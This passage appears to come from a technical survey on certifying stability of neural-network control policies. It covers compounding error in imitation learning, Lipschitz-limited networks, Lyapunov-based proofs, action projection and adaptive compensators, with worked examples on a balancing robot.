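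A walker with a positive exponent can step in an unpredictable pattern and still stay up, which is why the rewards were high. Young and Pugeault also found exponents of zero when the robots took no action, and concluded that the policies influence stability. That comparison is weak evidence that the policies cause the chaos, because a walker without control ends up on the floor, and its exponent there is a poor measure of how unstable it is when standing.

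### Smooth imitators and compounding error

An imitator's small mistakes can take the plant into states that the expert never visited, where the imitator makes larger ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this compounding can be exponential even on a plant that settles by itself. Their main result holds under these conditions:

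- The differences between any two runs of the plant die out exponentially, both without control and with the expert in charge.
- The learner does not know the plant's equations and sees only the expert's demonstrations, with no further trials.
- The imitator is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

There is then a family of tasks on which some learner can copy the expert with an average error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's own states. But for every learner restricted to such imitators, at least one task in the family leads to an error of order $1.05^H \epsilon_n$ after $H$ steps, up to a cap. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

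The core of the proof is a pair of plants with two states each. With one choice of numbers, they are

$$\text{plant 1:}\quad x_1' = 1.5\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = -0.75\,x_1 + u_2 ,$$
$$\text{plant 2:}\quad x_1' = -0.875\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = u_2 .$$

Both plants settle without control. In plant 1, $x_1$ would grow by itself, but its coupling with $x_2$ prevents this. In the relevant demonstrations $x_1$ is zero and both experts use $u_1 = -0.75\,x_2$, so the learner cannot tell the plants apart. Copying that command removes the coupling. Near the target, a smooth imitator also responds to $x_1$ with some fixed gain $a$. This multiplies $x_1$ by $1.5 + a$ in plant 1, which is stable only for $a$ between −2.5 and −0.5, and by $a - 0.875$ in plant 2, which is stable only for $a$ between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges do not overlap, so no single $a$ stabilizes both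 plants. Another part of the task ensures that the imitator makes a small error in $x_1$, which then grows in one of the plants.

Doing nothing would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the expert. In experiments on the full construction, random commands did better in the long run than all the learned policies. As training went on in these experiments, an ordinary imitator performed worse in the feedback loop even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

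Smoothness is part of the problem in this example, because a policy that reverses its response in ever narrower bands around zero can stabilise a one-state version in which the learner does not know the sign of the plant's response. The construction also fails for policies with memory or suitable randomness. The theorem does not cover a policy that learns by trial and error in the plant or a simulator, because such a learner can discover which plant it has.

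Simchowitz and colleagues also give a positive result that separates the two properties. If differences in the loop with the learned policy shrink as $C\rho^t$, and the policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, the extra cost of running it is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L)$$

times its average error on the expert's states, for costs that change no faster than the state and action. For the balancing robot this factor is 3.75 with $k = 1$ and 45 with $k = 0.25$. The smaller Lipschitz constant lowers the second part of the product slightly, but the slower recovery multiplies the first by 16.

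If the plant is unstable without control, errors can compound faster. Simchowitz and colleagues construct high-dimensional tasks on which the error grows like $2^H$ for every learner that sees only demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses. Demonstrations that cover enough of the surrounding states prevent this exponential growth, even for plain imitation on an unstable plant.

### Robots that already have stable low-level controllers

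Designers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that smoothness penalties reduce the shaking that damages real machines, and that many learned policies do not control an unstable plant directly. These policies choose target positions, and a fast conventional controller moves the joints there.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for robot arms. With a low-level controller that tracks positions, the arm and controller together form a plant that is stable in the sense the compounding theorem requires. The policy then no longer needs a minimum sensitivity, as with the plant whose growth factor is 0.8.

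A stable plant does not remove compounding error, since the main theorem already assumes stability. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations. If the chunks are long enough, the imitator's error on a stable plant no longer grows with the length of the task. The required chunk length increases only with the logarithm of the plant's and policy's constants. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate.

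Chunking works because the plant reduces errors while the policy is not reacting. Over four steps, a plant with growth factor 0.8 shrinks an error to 41% of its original size, while the balancing robot doubles it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues therefore call chunking "not a silver bullet". For unstable plants, they recommend adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations so that the learner sees how the expert recovers.

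How far the reply extends to legged robots depends on what the low-level controllers stabilise. They can hold every joint at its target angle while the whole body tips over, so a walking policy still has to react strongly enough to keep the robot upright.

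## Certificates for neural network policies

A certificate is a proof, usually produced by a computer program, that a property holds for every case in a stated set. For a neural network policy, the easiest property to certify is a limit on how much the policy's output can change for a given change in its input, because the proof requires no knowledge of the plant. A stability certificate has to cover the whole loop, so the engineer must again supply a model of the plant and state how wrong that model may be.

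### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Smoothness penalties lower a policy's sensitivity only in the states that occur in training. Barbara and colleagues instead used networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen limit $\gamma$, whatever weights training produces. The simplest construction, spectral normalisation, divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. No layer can then amplify a difference between two inputs, and neither can the usual activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers. Multiplying the output by $\gamma$ therefore gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most $\gamma$.

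Such a network often stays far below its limit, because an input that one layer stretches fully is usually not one that the next layer stretches fully. A Cayley layer reduces this waste by using an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths. Training adjusts a free matrix $Z$, and the layer computes its weights as

$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}, \qquad A = Z - Z^{\top} .$$

A Sandwich layer places an activation function between two matrices and limits how much the combination can stretch its inputs. The individual weight matrices may still stretch some inputs, as long as the whole network stays within the limit.

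Barbara and colleagues compared these constructions on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. They also looked for the smallest image disturbance that would make each policy lose. The table gives averages over four trained networks.

| Network | Limit $\gamma$ | Steepest slope found | Score | Random noise needed to beat it | Targeted attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
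| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

At a limit of 10, the spectrally normalised network never learned to play, while the Sandwich network scored almost as well as the ordinary network and withstood attacks ten times larger. The attacks altered the image to change the network's output as much as possible, regardless of the effect on the score, so a learned adversary might do the same damage with smaller changes.

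The limit is certain, but it applies to one decision at a time and doesn't show that the decision is good. If a policy picks the move with the highest output, and that output exceeds the next highest by $m$, then no change to the image smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,\gamma)$ can alter the choice.

A stability proof also needs the plant's gain. The damped pendulum, $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$, passes the small-gain test with any policy whose gain limit is below 0.5. No limit is low enough to prove that the balancing robot is stable, because every limit allows a policy that always outputs zero, and the robot falls over without control.

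### Limits on separate slopes, combined with a plant model

A single Lipschitz constant leaves out the direction of the policy's response. On the damped pendulum, a policy that pushes the pendulum further from rest is safe only if its slope is below 0.5, but one that opposes the movement may have a slope of up to 1.5. Jin and Lavaei account for direction by setting a lower and an upper limit on each partial derivative of the policy, which is the rate at which one command changes with one observation.

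Jin and Lavaei's proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls along every run of the undisturbed loop. For the balancing robot with $u = -x$ and motor error $d$, $V(x) = x^2$ is enough. Each step multiplies $V$ by $(0.2 - d)^2$, so $V$ falls whenever $d$ is between −0.8 and 1.2. For larger plants, they use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to search for a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$. If the search succeeds, the random variations that a learner adds to its commands have only a limited effect on the state, so the loop stays stable during and after training.

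They applied the method to a formation of four aircraft with 15 state variables and to a 39-node model of the New England power grid. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant for which they could prove stability.

| What the proof uses about the policy | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
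| Also the signs of the slopes | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The figures in the last row depend on an extra assumption. Jin and Lavaei read the signs from slopes recorded during training, so the proof applies only if the signs are the same in states that training never visited.

On the power grid, the learned policies cut the cost to 23.9, from 50.8 with the existing controller. Policies trained without a limit on the slopes did slightly better at first, but their performance began to decline after about 500 iterations. They eventually lost all their gains and started to destabilise the grid.

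The proof does not use the network's weights, so the network can be any size. It does require detailed knowledge of the plant, whose linear part must be stable and whose nonlinear part the engineer must bound. Jin and Lavaei do this for aircraft angles up to 90 degrees and grid phase differences up to 60 degrees. They prove that for linear plants the test is exact for a somewhat larger class of controllers, in which the response to each observation may vary independently. Any excess caution therefore comes from including these additional controllers.

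### Constraints on each activation

When the trained weights are available, the engineer can describe the network more precisely. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each activation with an inequality. If $v$ is the activation's input and $w$ its output, the inequality is

$$(w - \alpha v)(\beta v - w) \ge 0 ,$$

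which means that $w$ lies between $\alpha v$ and $\beta v$. The common activation $\tanh$ satisfies it everywhere with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$.

These values are too loose for an unstable plant. Suppose the balancing robot's policy is a single unit, $u = -\tanh(x)$, which never pushes harder than 1. The inequality with $\alpha = 0$ also allows $w = 0$ at every tilt, which would let the robot fall, so no proof that relies on it can succeed. But if the tilt stays within 2 degrees, $\alpha$ can be $\tanh(2)/2 \approx 0.48$. The next tilt is then between 0.2 and 0.72 times the current one, and the robot recovers. The same calculation works up to almost 5 degrees, which is the true limit for this policy.

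The more motor error the engineer wants to cover, the smaller the certified region. This policy tolerates motors up to 58% too weak for tilts up to 2 degrees, but just under 20% too weak for tilts up to 4 degrees.

For a whole network, the software treats every activation's output $w_i$ as a free number that only has to satisfy its own inequality. It looks for a matrix $P$ and weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

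$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - \alpha_i v_i)(\beta_i v_i - w_i) \;<\; 0$$

for every combination of state and outputs except zero. In the real network none of the terms in the sum is negative, so $V$ has to fall. Since every term is quadratic, the condition is a matrix inequality, which semidefinite programming can solve. The values $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ hold only while the inputs to the first layer stay within a chosen range. A further condition therefore keeps the ellipsoid $V(x) \le 1$ inside that range, and because $V$ falls, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it.

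The inequalities preserve the sign of each response, which a gain bound discards. For example, the two-unit network equal to $u = -0.4x$ failed the small-gain test on the damped pendulum because its gain bound was loose. Using one inequality per unit limits the network's response to between 0 and $-0.8x$. The loop then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and −0.3, so it is stable in every case.

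Yin and colleagues tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 $\tanh$ units. For an inverted pendulum with limited torque, they treated the difference between the angle and its sine as an uncertain part of the plant. The certified region lies within 42 degrees of upright. Their other plant, a car keeping its lane at 28 m/s, had four state variables. They certified a region for every steering error that is linear, does not change over time and has a gain of at most 0.1.

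For the car, they also used the bound on the slope of $\tanh$, which links each unit's outputs at successive time steps. This raised the determinant they use to measure the region from $3.2 \times 10^5$ to $1.1 \times 10^6$. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the region became about 85% larger. Using the slope bound added one state to the analysis for each unit in the network, which makes the computation longer.

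Newton and Papachristodoulou point out that controllers built with semidefinite programming use much smaller networks than image classifiers do, because large programs become intractable. They propose the activation $\phi(v) = 4v/(v^2 + 4)$, which needs no loose inequality because it satisfies the equation $\phi(v)\,(v^2 + 4) = 4v$ exactly. Software for polynomial problems can use this equation directly. The function stays close to $\tanh$ for small inputs but declines towards zero beyond $v = 2$, so a unit's output is small when its input is very large. Inequalities remain common in newer work. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses a version that compares two inputs to each activation, and acknowledges that this makes the results conservative.

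### Learned energy functions

A quadratic $V$ certifies an ellipsoid, which may fill little of the region from which the policy really recovers. A neural network can represent other shapes, so researchers also train a network for $V$, often together with the policy. Training lowers $V$ along sampled runs. The proof then has to show that $V$ falls from every state in a region, for example

$$c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \dot V(x) < 0 ,$$

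where $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the plant moves. A state that starts with $V$ below $c_2$ then ends up with $V$ at or below $c_1$ and stays there.

Verification programs prove such a condition by dividing the region into pieces and bounding the change in $V$ on each. For the robot with $u = -\tanh(x)$ and $V(x) = x^2$, a program might start with tilts between 1 and 2 degrees. On this interval, $1.2x$ is at most 2.4 and $\tanh(x)$ is at least 0.76, so the next tilt is at most 1.64. The current tilt may be as low as 1, so these bounds do not prove that $V$ falls. If the program halves the interval, the bounds succeed for tilts from 1.5 to 2 but just fail for tilts from 1 to 1.5. Halving the lower part completes the proof with three pieces.

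No finite number of pieces can reach the upright position, because the width of each piece has to shrink in proportion to the tilt. The condition therefore leaves out a small inner region $V < c_1$. To prove that the plant comes to rest exactly at its target, the engineer needs a separate argument for that region, such as a linear approximation. The number of pieces can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as with testing a plant on a grid of states.

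*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training these functions. Simple interval bounds, like those in the example, are often useless over large regions, and solvers that reason with logical formulas scale poorly. The paper's method also bounds the first and second derivatives of the network. Checking each piece of the region then takes slightly longer, but the bounds are much tighter, so the program needs far fewer pieces.

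The examples in recent work are still small:

- *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for a widely used verification program, applies the condition above to the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables. The user has to supply the plant's equations as code, along with the policy and $V$.
- *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a policy that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a plant with three state variables. The solver dReal confirmed the conditions throughout the chosen region.
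- *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a stability problem for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a plant that engineers usually describe with six state variables.

In the quadrotor problem, a small neural network trained to approximate the physics replaces the equations, which makes verification programs' task easier. A proof for this network does not carry over to the quadrotor unless someone also bounds the approximation error. The iron-ball paper estimates the plant from data as a weighted combination of chosen functions, so its proof assumes that these functions can describe the real ball.

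The iron-ball paper also reports, as a sign that the policy recovers from more states than the proof covers, that $V$ falls in a larger set than the certified one. That may be true, but the plant could leave the larger set while $V$ is still falling. No run may leave a certified region, so the proofs use sets of the form $V \le c$.

A proof for one set of equations does not cover modelling errors. To cover them, the program must show that $V$ decreases for every plant in an uncertainty set, so each uncertain mass or friction coefficient adds another variable whose range it must divide into pieces.

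### Projecting each action onto a safe set

Donti and colleagues avoid analysing the network. They let it propose any action, then replace the proposal with the nearest action that is certain to lower a known energy function. Their main version works as follows:

1. Write the plant as $\dot x = Ax + Bu + Gw$, where $w$ contains outside disturbances and modelling errors. Its size may be at most $\|Cx + Du\|$, with known matrices $C$ and $D$.
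2. Use semidefinite programming to find a linear controller $u = Kx$ and a function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ that satisfy $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ for every permitted $w$. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast $V$ has to fall.
3. At each state, compute the set of all actions that satisfy $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ even for the worst $w$. The set is never empty, because it contains $Kx$.
4. Let the network propose an action. If the action is outside the set, replace it with the nearest one inside.
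5. Train the network with the projection in place, using any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose the balancing robot's motors may be up to 50% too weak or too strong, and the tilt must shrink by at least 10% per step. At a tilt of 2 degrees, every command between −1.2 and −2.8 achieves this. If the network outputs −2, the robot carries it out, and if it outputs −0.5, the robot uses −1.2 instead. Within the permitted range, there is no limit on how sharply the network's output can change. If the motor strength may be off by more than 75%, no command meets the requirement, and the engineer has to accept a slower recovery or a smaller uncertainty set.

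When the limit on $w$ does not depend on the action ($D = 0$), the projection can be computed with a short formula. Otherwise, the controller must solve a small convex problem at every step. In either case, the stability condition applies from the start of training, when the network's proposals are still poor.

Donti and colleagues trained policies with PPO, then tested them against disturbances designed to raise the cost as much as the limits allowed. Each table cell gives the cost under normal conditions, then under these disturbances.

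| Plant | PPO | RARL | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random plant, $D = 0$ | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random plant, $D \ne 0$ | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 7.7 / 138 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
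| Small power grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The projected policy remained stable on every plant and had a lower cost than the robust linear controller under normal conditions. RARL, which has no stability proof, became unstable on the two random plants. But under the worst disturbances, the projected policy's cost was nine times that of the linear controller on the power grid and more than twice as high on the first random plant. The projection guarantees that $V$ falls, but it does not tightly limit the cost along the way.

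The method is conservative because it fixes one quadratic $V$ in advance. The projection rejects actions that briefly raise this $V$, even when they are safe. Donti and colleagues acknowledge that the plants were small by the standards of reinforcement learning. The random ones had five state variables and three inputs. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the limits on $w$ hold only near the resting point, so the tests had to start within a smaller region from which $V$ keeps the plant where those limits hold.

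### Correcting a finished policy while it runs

An adaptive compensator leaves the policy unchanged and cancels part of the difference between the real plant and the model. In L1 adaptive control, for example, a predictor uses the nominal model to calculate what the plant should do, and an update rule turns the prediction error into an estimate of the unknown disturbance. A filter then smooths the estimate before the controller subtracts it from the policy's command.

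A simplified version for the balancing robot is

$$u_t = \pi(x_t) - h_t , \qquad h_{t+1} = (1-c)\,h_t + c\,\big(x_{t+1} - 1.2\,x_t - u_t\big) .$$

The last bracket is the part of the movement that the nominal model does not predict, and $c$ sets how quickly the filter follows it. Under a steady push that adds 0.1 degrees per step, the tilt settles at 2 degrees with the over-smoothed policy $u = -0.25x$, but with the compensator the robot returns to upright.

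The next table shows how much of each command the motors may deliver before the robot falls.

| Policy | No compensator | Slow filter, $c = 0.2$ | No smoothing, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -0.25x$ | 0.80 to 8.8 | 0.45 to 4.9 | 0.17 to 1.8 |
| $u = -x$ | 0.20 to 2.2 | 0.19 to 1.96 | 0.17 to 1.37 |

With the slow filter, the over-smoothed policy tolerates losing about 55% of motor strength, up from 20%. The other policy gains almost nothing. In every case the compensator lowers the upper limit on motor strength, because motors that are too strong also amplify the corrections, and a faster filter makes this worse.

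The policy can be a network of any size, since the compensator needs only its commands. The stability proof for L1 adaptive control still needs a nominal model for the predictor and bounds on the unknown disturbance, including how strongly it can depend on the state. The filter must satisfy a version of the small-gain condition based on these bounds. If it does, the real plant's behaviour stays within a calculable distance of what the policy would produce on a nearly ideal plant. The compensator can fully cancel only errors that act through the same channels as the motors. For example, it cannot cancel a sideways push on a robot whose motors only move it forwards.

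The proof also assumes that the policy stabilises the nominal plant. With the policy $u = -0.042x$, which was optimal for a discount of 0.6, the robot falls even when its motors are exact. The prediction error is then zero, so the compensator does nothing.
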